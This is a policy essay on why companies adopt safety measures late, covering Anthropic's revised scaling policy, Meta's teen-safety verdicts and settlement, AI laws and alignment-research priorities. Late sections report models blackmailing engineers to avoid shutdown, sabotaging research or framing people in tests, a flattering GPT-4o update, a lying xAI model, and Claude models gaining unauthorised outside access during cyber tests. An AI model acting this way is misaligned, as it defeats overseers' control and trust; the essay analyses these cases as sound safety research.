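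The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the company's general promise to pause but kept its existing protections, including the classifiers for weapons-related requests. Security strong enough to stop most state-backed attackers from stealing a model became a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

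Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe. In the second case, it must do at least as well as they do. In the terms of the table, Anthropic will be careful if it is so far ahead that caution would do it little harm, or if it is sure the other firm is careful too. It also promised a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding.

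Karnofsky's own explanation relies less on the collective action problem than the policy does. He writes that today's situation "does not fit the 'prisoner's dilemma' model" (the standard name for a game like the one in the table) because some companies close behind the leaders would see any pause as an opportunity. If Firm B values joint caution at 1 instead of 6, it prefers a race, and the firms will not reach an agreement even if they trust each other.

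His other reasons concern the old promise's effects inside Anthropic. The company expected that models might soon reach capabilities for which the policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no way to achieve that in time without a pause that could last years. Declaring that a model had reached those capabilities would therefore have been extremely damaging, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in. He also doubted that a pause would alarm anyone else, because there may be a long period in which a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic turned on stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its models would help people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence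 that the risk was high.

One later event supports his argument about pressure. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. Such an admission is easier to make when it doesn't trigger a pause. But Anthropic had also revised the threshold's definition since February, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose risks.

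Critics objected to the broken promise as much as to the new policy. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims but that he had seen few specifics. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. She also reports that xAI adopted a rule against releasing models that lied more than half the time on a particular test, and a week later released one that lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the rule didn't apply to a coding model.

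Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation.

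Anthropic has since moved some way towards its critics. By July 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* said the company "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the two situations. In November the company delayed the release of its latest model by six weeks because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough, and limited employees' use of the model, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). So a company can hold back a model at some expense even when no binding promise requires it. But six weeks is short, and delaying a release doesn't stop the company from training the next model.

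*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes laws that would slow development, though he still considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He also believes that competition can improve safety. He writes that companies become much more interested in a responsible practice when people who turned them down say they joined Anthropic because of it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that this happens but replies that a company that stays ahead to set an example also makes its rivals go faster. Whether that is a good trade depends on how safe the example is, and he considers Anthropic's best practice "still woefully inadequate".

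## What led to later adoption: courts, laws and rivals

Deployers sometimes refuse a measure for years, then adopt it soon after a court, a government or a business partner puts pressure on them. If no new technique was invented in the meantime, the obstacle was probably a lack of demand more than a lack of technique. Suppose this sequence is four times as likely when lack of demand was the obstacle as when something else was. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then be 80% confident that the obstacle was lack of demand.

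Techniques improve and costs fall during the years a lawsuit takes, so a court may be credited with an adoption that engineering progress made possible. Pressure can also make a deployer adopt a measure that was never worth its cost. For example, a company would spend $4 million on a measure to avoid a $10 million fine, even if the measure prevented only $1 million in harm. Later adoption therefore shows that the deployer could build and afford the measure, but not that it was worth the cost.

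### Apple's hold over Instagram

In 2020, Meta's staff scrambled to respond after someone solicited the 12-year-old child of an Apple executive on Instagram. An internal document, quoted in New Mexico's complaint against Meta, called this "the kind of thing that pisses Apple off" to the point of threatening to remove Meta from the App Store (Ortutay, 2024, *Meta's 'historical reluctance' to protect children on Instagram laid bare*). Instagram forecast that private accounts would reduce its daily teenage users by about 2% over five years. Removal from the App Store could have cut it off from new iPhone users of every age.

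In July 2020, an employee asked what Meta was doing about child grooming. A colleague answered, "Somewhere between zero and negligible" and called child safety "an explicit non-goal this half". Another document from that month shows that some safeguards on Facebook were missing from Instagram, so Meta already had at least part of the technique. In March 2021, Instagram announced limits on messages from adults to minors.

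New Mexico argues that Meta treated the problem as urgent "when it had to". The dates are consistent with this, but several months passed before the limits were introduced, and Apple was not the only one complaining. The document also doesn't make clear whether Apple had threatened Meta over this incident or Meta's staff merely feared that it would. Meta said the legal complaint relied on selective quotes.

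### The verdicts of 2026

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, according to PPC Land (2026). Zuckerberg had defended Instagram's cosmetic-surgery filters at the trial, which concerned a young woman's mental health. Meta earned that much from advertising about every 13 minutes in the second quarter of 2026, so the verdict mattered more for its implications for the many similar claims awaiting trial. Both companies have appealed, according to Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (2026).

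New Mexico won much more, starting on 24 March, when a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. In August, after a separate trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram had created a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. TechSpot's *Meta's child-safety failures will cost it another $567 million* (2026) reports that $420 million of this will fund treatment for young people and the rest will fund prevention and screening. In October, New Mexico won a separate $25 billion judgment over the deception of Facebook users.

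Biedscheid also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month across the two apps and ordered Meta to hide like counts unless a parent approves otherwise. He declined to order changes to infinite scroll, autoplay or recommendation algorithms, because of concerns about free speech, technical difficulty and competition. Meta said it would appeal.

### What Meta agreed to in August

The states' own trial against Meta opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and the two sides settled eight days later. The judge entered the agreement as a consent judgment, which a court can enforce like any other order. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability.

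Most of the terms concern default settings for users under 18, and a teenager generally needs a parent's permission to relax them. The deadlines come from PPC Land.

| Measure | What Meta must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Interrupt use at 60 and 90 minutes a day, and show a notice after 15 minutes without a break | December 2026 |
| Feed choice | Offer a chronological feed of accounts the teenager follows | December 2026 |
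| Time limit | Stop access after two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram | February 2027 |
| Night block | Stop access from midnight to 6 a.m. | February 2027 |
| Like counts | Hide them on everyone's posts | February 2027 |
| Cosmetic-procedure filters | Disable them | February 2027 |
| Age checks | Meet error targets in tests by an accredited outside body | August 2027 |
| Detection of children under 13 | Run a new model on every account | August 2028 |

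The settlement's deadlines roughly indicate which measures were technically difficult. Meta got four months to add pauses, which Instagram had offered in a weaker form since 2021, and six months for hidden like counts, which it had built by 2019. It got up to two years for the model that detects children. Demand is a convincing explanation for the delay in hiding likes, but much less so for the delay in reliable age checks. Before it settled, Meta had also begun blocking teenagers from cosmetic-surgery filters and making their accounts private, so some of the terms only prevent it from reversing changes it had already begun.

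Meta accepted the terms as a package, so it may have agreed to hide like counts in return for keeping infinite scroll, which the agreement does not restrict. The settlement shows that Meta preferred the whole package to continuing the trial, but not how much it wanted to avoid any single measure.

The limits also have large exceptions. Messages and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineer, objects that time limits do nothing about what teenagers see on the apps. He told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (*Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, 2026) that two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day would still be harmful, and that the agreement lets Meta define harm.

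The chronological feed remains optional, but Meta must offer it to each new teenage user within 10 days and then every 90 days, unless the user turns the reminders off. Meta can't preselect an answer. Uptake should be higher than for Instagram's earlier opt-in settings, because teenagers don't have to find the option themselves.

### Age checks and the auditor

Almost every term of the agreement depends on Meta knowing which users are teenagers, so the agreement caps the share of teenagers that an age check may wrongly classify as adults, which it calls the false positive rate. For technology licensed from an outside supplier, the cap after one year is 3% for ages 13 to 15 and 10% for ages 16 and 17. For Meta's own technology, the caps for the same age groups start at 7% and 14% and fall to 5% and 10% after two years.

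The targets don't limit the opposite error, classifying adults as teenagers. A mediocre classifier could therefore pass the test by misclassifying enough adults, who would then have to prove their age. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, says the agreement fails to account for such trade-offs.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years, with access to internal data, documents and staff. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but other recommendations aren't binding. The full reports will be confidential, but the auditor must publish summaries. PPC Land expects the first summary to take more than a year. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit for people who have worked on platform safety, complained that parents are unlikely to see the actual data (Bansal and Hendrix,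 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

The rules for pauses contain a small but useful reform. Meta must give the auditor data on how well the pauses work. To be presumed compliant, it must also assess possible improvements and either adopt them or document why it declined, in a form an outsider can read.

### Seventeen or eighteen billion dollars

News reports put the settlement at either $17 billion or $18 billion, mainly because some include Texas's share. Under the agreement with the other states, Meta is to make ten annual payments, with $11.66 billion guaranteed and $5.02 billion conditional on what its rivals do. Another $459 million settles older privacy claims, and $75 million covers the states' legal costs. The total is $17.2 billion, close to the $17.1 billion that state officials announced. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, which brings the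 combined figure to roughly $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

Meta (2026) uses the larger figure and lists Texas among the participants. It divides the money into about $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion conditional. Even with Texas added, these amounts still differ slightly from the published schedule.

Spread over ten years, the full $17.2 billion is $1.72 billion a year, less than 1% of the $201 billion in revenue that PBS reports for Meta in 2025. It is a much larger share of what Meta earns from teenagers, which is under about $2 billion a year if Zuckerberg's testimony is right. The guaranteed payments alone are $1.17 billion a year. Meta owes the guaranteed payments whether or not the pauses and time limits work, so its incentive to keep those measures running comes from the court's power to enforce them.

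New Mexico's $942 million judgment helps explain why Meta settled. It comes to about $450 for each of the state's 2.1 million residents, while the August settlement comes to at most $60 per resident of the places that joined. If all of those places had won as much per resident as New Mexico did, Meta would have owed almost $130 billion. Even a 15% chance of that would justify paying $17 billion to settle. The comparison is crude, because state laws differ and New Mexico could still lose on appeal, but it shows how a single verdict can make it worthwhile for a company to adopt measures it had found too expensive.

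### Limits that tighten if rivals agree

Meta promised to tighten its restrictions if its competitors Snap, TikTok and YouTube all adopt equivalent time limits and age checks, whether through a settlement, a law or a voluntary commitment that an auditor certifies. The daily limit would then fall to one hour per app and two hours in total, and the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta would also have to keep both for ten years instead of five.

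When Meta announced the settlement, it called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures "right away", arguing that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. The argument serves Meta's interests but may well be correct. Suppose the limit cuts a teenager's Instagram use by an hour, and the teenager then spends 45 more minutes on TikTok. Meta loses an hour of use, but the teenager's total use falls by only 15 minutes.

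This is a version of the collective action problem that AI developers face over safety testing, and the clause is an attempt to solve it. Meta has less reason to fear stricter limits, since they apply only when its main rivals have them too. The direct reward for the rivals' agreement goes to the states, not the rivals. The states receive the conditional $5 billion only if all three rivals adopt the limits and the most profitable ones also take on payments at least as large as Meta's conditional share. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls this a "bounty" and found no precedent for a company paying officials to impose rules on its competitors.

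Two days after the announcement, the three rivals had not said whether they would match the terms, according to *TikTok, YouTube, Snap hold key to ultimate success of US states' deal* (Swift, 2026). A month later, TikTok settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Keller considers TikTok's promises on product changes weak compared with Meta's.

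That could weaken Meta's limits as well. If a state that settled with Meta, such as Alabama, later gives a rival easier terms on time limits, age checks or auditing, it must relax Meta's terms to match. The clause stops officials from favouring one company over another, but it can also let the least demanding settlement set the standard for every company in a state. To avoid this, states would have to insist on equally strict terms from every company.

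### Laws in Europe and California

A law can bind all competitors at once without their agreement. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark the text, images, audio and video it produces in a way that software can detect. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and older systems had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

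This duty led OpenAI to watermark ChatGPT's text by default in the EU but not elsewhere. The Act requires marks to be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. The standard can therefore rise as techniques improve, but a company can also argue that its weak watermark is the best anyone can do.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires the largest providers to embed hidden labels in AI-made images, video and audio and to give the public a free tool that detects them. The state postponed the start from January to August 2026. The law doesn't cover text, so it doesn't help teachers check whether an essay was written by AI.

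Since January 2026, another California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and follow it. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. This makes it riskier to break a published promise, but developers still write their own promises and can revise them, as Anthropic did with its policy on pausing.

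California's law on companion chatbots took effect the same month. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including by referring users to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

Judging by the allegations in the Raine case, such a minimum might achieve little. By March 2025, Adam Raine was spending nearly four hours a day with ChatGPT, so a reminder every three hours would have reached him about once a day at most. From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they make each year. A high number could mean that the system detects people in distress, or that it keeps showing the same helpline to someone who isn't helped by it. The law also requires operators to prevent dangerous content, which could do more good,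 but this depends on models remaining reliable in long conversations.

### Do compulsory measures work?

It is too early to judge Meta's settlement, but South Korea has tried a similar night block. For about ten years from 2011, a law barred children under 16 from playing online games between midnight and 6 a.m. Korean researchers who evaluated it in 2017 found that it had added only about a minute and a half to teenagers' sleep. Some children logged in with their parents' identity numbers, and the law largely exempted mobile games. Meta's block is harder to avoid in some ways because Meta must look for teenagers' second accounts, but teenagers can still open another company's app.

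Australia bars children under 16 from having accounts on major social networks. PPC Land reports that by August 2026, Meta had removed access to 756,000 Australian accounts it judged to belong to children under 16. This shows that Meta can enforce an age limit on a large scale when a law requires it, but not how many of those children opened new accounts or moved to other services, or whether any of them are better off.

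The American settlement could produce better evidence because it doesn't cover Florida, which is still suing Meta. Researchers could compare sleep and unwanted contact among teenagers in Florida and neighbouring Georgia before and after the changes, but only if Meta kept its old settings in Florida and shared the data. Meta says the agreement will set up a research foundation, to which it will give data from users who consent. PPC Land found no mention of a foundation in the signed agreement, though, so it is unclear whether the states could enforce that promise.

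### Objections to forcing adoption

Age checks require information from adults as well as children. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that they will reduce anonymity and expose more people to data breaches and government requests for their data. The agreement requires Meta to delete data collected only for age checks once the company no longer needs it, which reduces but does not eliminate the danger. The objection is strongest for people who have reason to fear the authorities. It applies much less to hidden like counts and break reminders, which Meta could turn on for everyone without checking ages.

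The free-expression objection is partly about how the states got the measures. Lawfare calls the settlement "jawboning", meaning that officials pressed a company into speech restrictions that the American constitution would not let them impose directly. Keller adds that affected users, including children, had no real chance to challenge the terms. Meta had good lawyers and could choose whether to settle, unlike a 16-year-old who uses Instagram to organise a protest. The objection is stronger for some terms than for others. A night block stops teenagers from posting and reading, while a ban on nose-slimming filters restricts very little that anyone would defend as speech.

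AEI, a free-market think tank, lists "regulatory capture via litigation" among the criticisms, since Meta helped write rules it now wants its rivals to follow. Rules negotiated with one company can easily suit that company's product. For example, a two-hour limit may hurt an app that people scroll for hours more than one they use mostly for messages, which don't count toward the limit.

Detailed rules also go out of date. The agreement describes what teenagers did on their phones in 2026, down to the 22-minute video. Its definition of a new competitor excludes AI chatbots, so the clause on rivals won't cover chatbot companions even if teenagers leave Instagram for them. Courts can modify the judgment, but the products may change again while both sides prepare their arguments and the judge decides.

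Béjar told Bansal and Hendrix that the agreement needed "effectiveness obligations", which would require Meta to achieve results. Such a rule could set a maximum share of teenagers who receive an unwanted sexual advance in a given week and let Meta decide how to meet it. Meta already asked teenagers about this in its 2021 survey. The target would still apply if Meta redesigned its apps, and would give the company a reason to invent better safety measures. Someone other than Meta would have to run the survey, since a company facing a penalty for a high number has an incentive to word the question to produce a lower one.

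## What this implies for priorities in alignment work

Alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what people want, and most of it is technical. Yet Meta, xAI and the British police already had workable techniques for much of what they declined to do. If developers treat measures against more dangerous behaviour the same way, researchers might do more good by making safe systems cheaper, or by giving developers a reason to want them, than by inventing better methods that nobody uses. But technical research is still needed for systems much more capable than people, because nobody yet knows how to align them, and developers' wanting a method won't produce one.

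### Making safety cheaper

The alignment tax is whatever a developer gives up by making a system aligned. According to Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano used the term in a 2019 talk and credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Developers can become more willing to accept this loss, or researchers can reduce it. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) discusses ways to reduce it, such as designing algorithms that are easier to align and finding aligned versions of existing algorithms that work about as well.

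Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, distinguished three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability, a development tax is the money and staff time that alignment takes, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. He suggests measuring the performance tax by how much extra computation the aligned model needs to do as well as the unaligned one. If it has to attempt every task twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts at a tenth of its tasks and one at the rest, the extra computation is 30%. (Leike's post gives 40%, which counts the first attempt as well.)

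Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch to another. His example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. More people adopted those two rivals, though he notes that the products differed in other ways.

Training from human feedback largely avoided this problem. A language model trained only to predict text is hard to use because it hasn't been trained to help. Developers first train it on good answers written by people. People then compare several of the model's own answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

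OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The first version did worse on some standard tests of translation and question answering, but OpenAI mostly fixed this by mixing some of the original training text back in. Customers liked the result, and people on average preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Leike roughly guesses that InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Anthropic and DeepMind soon trained assistants in similar ways, although no law required it, because it made the product better.

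The drawback is that this kind of training rewards whatever raters and users like. OpenAI used the same family of methods, with thumbs-up ratings as one signal, for the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. A technique that spreads because it pleases customers will tend to reduce the harms they dislike and may increase the ones they enjoy. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment techniques that speed up useful technology would be good on balance, but acknowledges that robust ones are still lacking.

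Engineering also can't remove every drawback of a safety measure. Anthropic cut the extra computation for its weapons classifiers from 23.7% to about 1%. But a break reminder works by getting people to use the app less, so a better reminder would reduce Instagram's usage more. Private accounts are similar, since they prevent contact with strangers, and some of that contact kept teenagers coming back. Research can't do much to reduce these losses, so the developer has to become more willing to accept them.

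A developer that uses a model for its own alignment research can accept a higher alignment tax, because no customer can switch to a rival. Leike calculates that if this research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next system, a tax of 1,000% raises that to only 11%. The developer could therefore afford to use a trustworthy model even if it were slow and expensive. Delay would still matter if other AI systems were improving faster than the research.

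### Raising demand

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, took nearly the opposite view of what researchers should work on. He scored ten fields by how much new work in them would help prevent human extinction or a comparable disaster. He calls the scores entirely subjective. The table gives seven of them.

| Field | What it studies | Score |
|---|---|---|
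| Preference learning | How to learn what people want | 1/10 |
| Robustness | How to keep systems reliable in new conditions | 1/10 |
| Side-effect minimisation | How to avoid unintended damage | 4/10 |
| Fairness | How to make automated decisions fair | 6/10 |
| Computational social choice | How to combine many people's wishes into one decision | 7/10 |
| Interpretability | How to understand a system's reasoning | 8/10 |
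| Accountability | How to hold AI systems and their developers to account | 8/10 |

Training from human feedback is a form of preference learning, which shares the lowest score. Critch reasons that companies will pay for this work anyway, because it helps them sell products and advertising. He also thinks that progress in alignment brings powerful systems into use sooner and leaves less time to negotiate treaties about them.

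He would rather have researchers prepare for what he calls governance demands, meaning social and political pressure on developers to produce or avoid some large effect on society. Lawmakers are reluctant to require something that looks impossible. A company can easily call a demand unreasonable if the necessary algorithm is ten years away, but this is harder once computer scientists have published a solution. Technical research can therefore increase demand as well as meet it, if researchers guess correctly what the public will want and don't exaggerate how well their solutions work.

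The cases against Meta give this argument some support. The states could insist on hidden like counts within six months because Instagram had built them by 2019. By contrast, a New Mexico judge declined to order changes to recommendation algorithms, partly because of technical difficulty. But adoption can still be slow after a technique is finished, as teenagers will get hidden like counts by default more than seven years after the first tests.

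In the comments on the post, Christiano defended alignment work. Critch assumes that developers release a system once it is reliable enough, so better alignment techniques mostly lead to earlier release. Christiano thinks it more plausible that developers weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, in which case better techniques also make the released system more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly right.

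ChatGPT's history fits Christiano's account better. OpenAI released it long before it could respond safely in long conversations about suicide, and later training considerably improved the answers users received. Lawsuits were also putting pressure on OpenAI by then, so the improvement wasn't due to technique alone. Christiano's main argument doesn't depend on this dispute. He argues that AI systems more competent than people might try to do things nobody wants, and that this would happen less often if developers could control what their systems are trying to do.

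Daniel Filan, another commenter, worried that many governance demands are unjust or useless, such as regulations that protect established companies from new competitors. South Korea's night block on games had plenty of political demand, but it gave teenagers about a minute and a half more sleep. Anyone who tries to raise demand also has to direct it towards measures that work.

Evidence of danger is one way to raise demand for safety measures. In 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which AI models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the experiments was "to have something to describe to policymakers". A vivid demonstration can make people take a risk seriously, but sceptics can fairly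 object that a fictional dilemma reveals little about how often a model would do this in real use.

### How the developer decides

Whether to make safety measures less burdensome or make developers more willing to adopt them depends partly on how a developer chooses among measures. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a developer that will give up a limited amount of usefulness for safety. People outside the developer can help by improving techniques, so that each sacrifice yields more safety, or by increasing the safety budget, which is how much usefulness the developer will sacrifice.

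Shlegeris thinks this model works well for a "rushed reasonable developer", which agrees with the safety researcher about the risks but can't slow down, perhaps because it believes it would be disastrous if a competitor a year behind caught up. This developer will adopt whatever reduces risk most for the resources required, so techniques that need fewer resources are valuable.

The model can also work under what he calls "limited political will", when the developer cares less about the risks but will make limited concessions. For example, valuable employees might threaten to quit and then choose which changes to ask for. Because they work there, they know what is worth asking for and can see whether the company does it. Employees who can only argue for changes may get much less. In August 2020, five teams at Meta recommended private accounts for teenagers, but the growth team objected and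 prevailed.

The model fails when the developer is trying to satisfy third parties with different beliefs, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. Suppose measure X would prevent 8 units of harm but outsiders can't check it, while measure Y would prevent only 2 but a regulator can easily see it working. Both cost 4, which is the most the developer will spend. A developer that wants to reduce harm would adopt X, but one that wants to satisfy the regulator would adopt Y, even if researchers halved the cost of X.

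Much of the later adoption at Meta and OpenAI looks more like this than like an efficient trade between safety and usefulness. California requires companion chatbots to remind minors to take breaks, a rule that is easy to verify but may achieve little. Outside pressure can still produce good measures, such as Detroit's rule against arrests based only on a facial recognition search, which is also easy to verify and targets the kind of mistake that put Robert Williams in jail.

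A law could avoid this problem by limiting the risk itself and letting each developer find the cheapest way to comply. Shlegeris doubts this will happen for the worst risks. He expects AI companies to run something like a 10% or 20% risk per year of AI systems taking control from people, and he thinks a government that believed this would do something far more drastic than set a limit. He would also be suspicious of any official risk assessment that a company passed.

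Few people would accept his numbers without much more argument, but the difficulty remains even if the risk is lower. An auditor can check whether Meta's users report fewer unwanted sexual advances over time, but there is no comparable count for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

When third parties matter most, Shlegeris recommends judging a proposed measure by its political feasibility, which includes how much it would burden the company, which groups like it, and how easily outsiders can understand and verify it. He also favours techniques that still work if the company isn't sincerely trying to make them succeed. He thinks a few employees using techniques that require few resources could prevent a good deal of harm, but he has become relatively more interested in pushing companies to make larger sacrifices.

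### Effect multiplied by adoption

A simple way to compare these strategies is to multiply the chance that developers adopt a measure by how much it would reduce a risk. The table uses invented numbers.

| | Effect if adopted | Chance of adoption | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong measure | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Weak measure | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Strong measure, perfected | 100% | 5% | 5% |
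| Strong measure, with more demand | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Weak measure, improved | 25% | 60% | 15% |

At first, the weak measure is more than twice as valuable as the strong one. Making the strong measure more effective can't change that order, because even a perfect version with a 5% chance of adoption would reduce risk by only 5%. The strong measure overtakes the weak one only if its chance of adoption rises above 12%, and at 30% it reduces risk by 15%. Improving the weak measure's effect to 25% would reduce risk by the same amount. Low demand is therefore a reason to choose technical projects carefully rather than to give up technical work.

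The calculation leaves out how hard each improvement would be to achieve. Raising the chance of adoption from 5% to 30% might take a new law or several years of lawsuits. Instagram took about five years to make teenagers' accounts private by default after one of its researchers recommended it. Sometimes the easiest way to raise the chance is technical. For example, a classifier can become worth using when it costs less to run.

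Adopting the weak measure may also reduce the pressure on developers to adopt the strong one. If this cuts the strong measure's chance of adoption from 30% to 15%, the strong measure contributes 7.5 points and the weak one at most 6. The total is at most 13.5 points, less than the 15 from campaigning for the strong measure alone.

The 50% figure for the strong measure is also an assumption, and it would be hard to establish. If a technique that works on today's models has only a one-in-five chance of working on far more capable ones, its expected reduction falls from 15% to 3%. Finding out whether it works may then be more urgent than getting it adopted.

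### What alignment techniques could do by late 2026

Leike, who later moved to Anthropic, is fairly optimistic about current models. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that simple interventions have been very effective. But he describes this as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once models act in ways that people can't understand, developers will find it much harder to write good training data or judge the results. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned, but that he remained very worried about future ones.

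The best evidence on what works comes from Anthropic's attempts to get rid of the blackmail problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, different kinds of extra training. They then tested whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime when it had a motive and an opportunity.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
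|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of these explained examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice row is the most interesting because in its training examples a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, whereas in the tests the AI has to act. It also took only about as much text as 25 novels. The quality of the text mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles Anthropic had written for it, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

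They also ran separate audits covering a wider range of situations. In these audits, training on temptations like those in the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour, while training on the advice produced the best overall result. A model trained on something close to its safety test may therefore get an excellent score but be hardly safer. Leike writes that this kind of misbehaviour has been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on scenarios similar to the tests, and that it misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations.

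The obstacle here seems to have been a lack of technical knowledge, which research partly remedied. Anthropic wanted to fix the behaviour but at first didn't know what caused it or which kinds of training would carry over to new situations. The researchers concluded that earlier safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats. When Claude had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned from other text, probably including science fiction about dangerous AI. Once Anthropic had methods that worked, it used them in its newer models without a lawsuit forcing it to.

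AI may soon do much of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery, then test the methods on a model and refine them. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the problems, also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, and beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

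Researchers already knew how to measure these problems. Anthropic cautions that the audits only approximate real misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. If the results hold up, human researchers should probably shift some of their time from failures that have a good benchmark to those that don't.

Lindsey (2026), writing from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less encouraging. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice dataset, since Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the best of many attempts. Developers can already catch some misbehaviour easily by reading a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey warns that this is becoming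 less effective because newer models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down.

Some failures have already affected real computer systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual safeguards for the tests, and an error in another organisation's test environment let the models reach the internet. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's own tests.

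Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies as causes poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic could have prevented the error in the test environment without new research. But it had described both model faults in earlier publications and still hadn't eliminated them. Since it had good reasons to do so, the obstacle was probably, at least partly, a lack of effective techniques. It could still have kept those models out of such tests until it had a remedy.

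### How far the past cases carry over

There are good reasons to expect developers of advanced AI to behave as they did in the past. Some of these developers are the same companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. They still compete for users, and launch tests still detect a drop in usage far more easily than a rare disaster. Anthropic cited its competitors' behaviour as a reason for dropping its general promise to pause.

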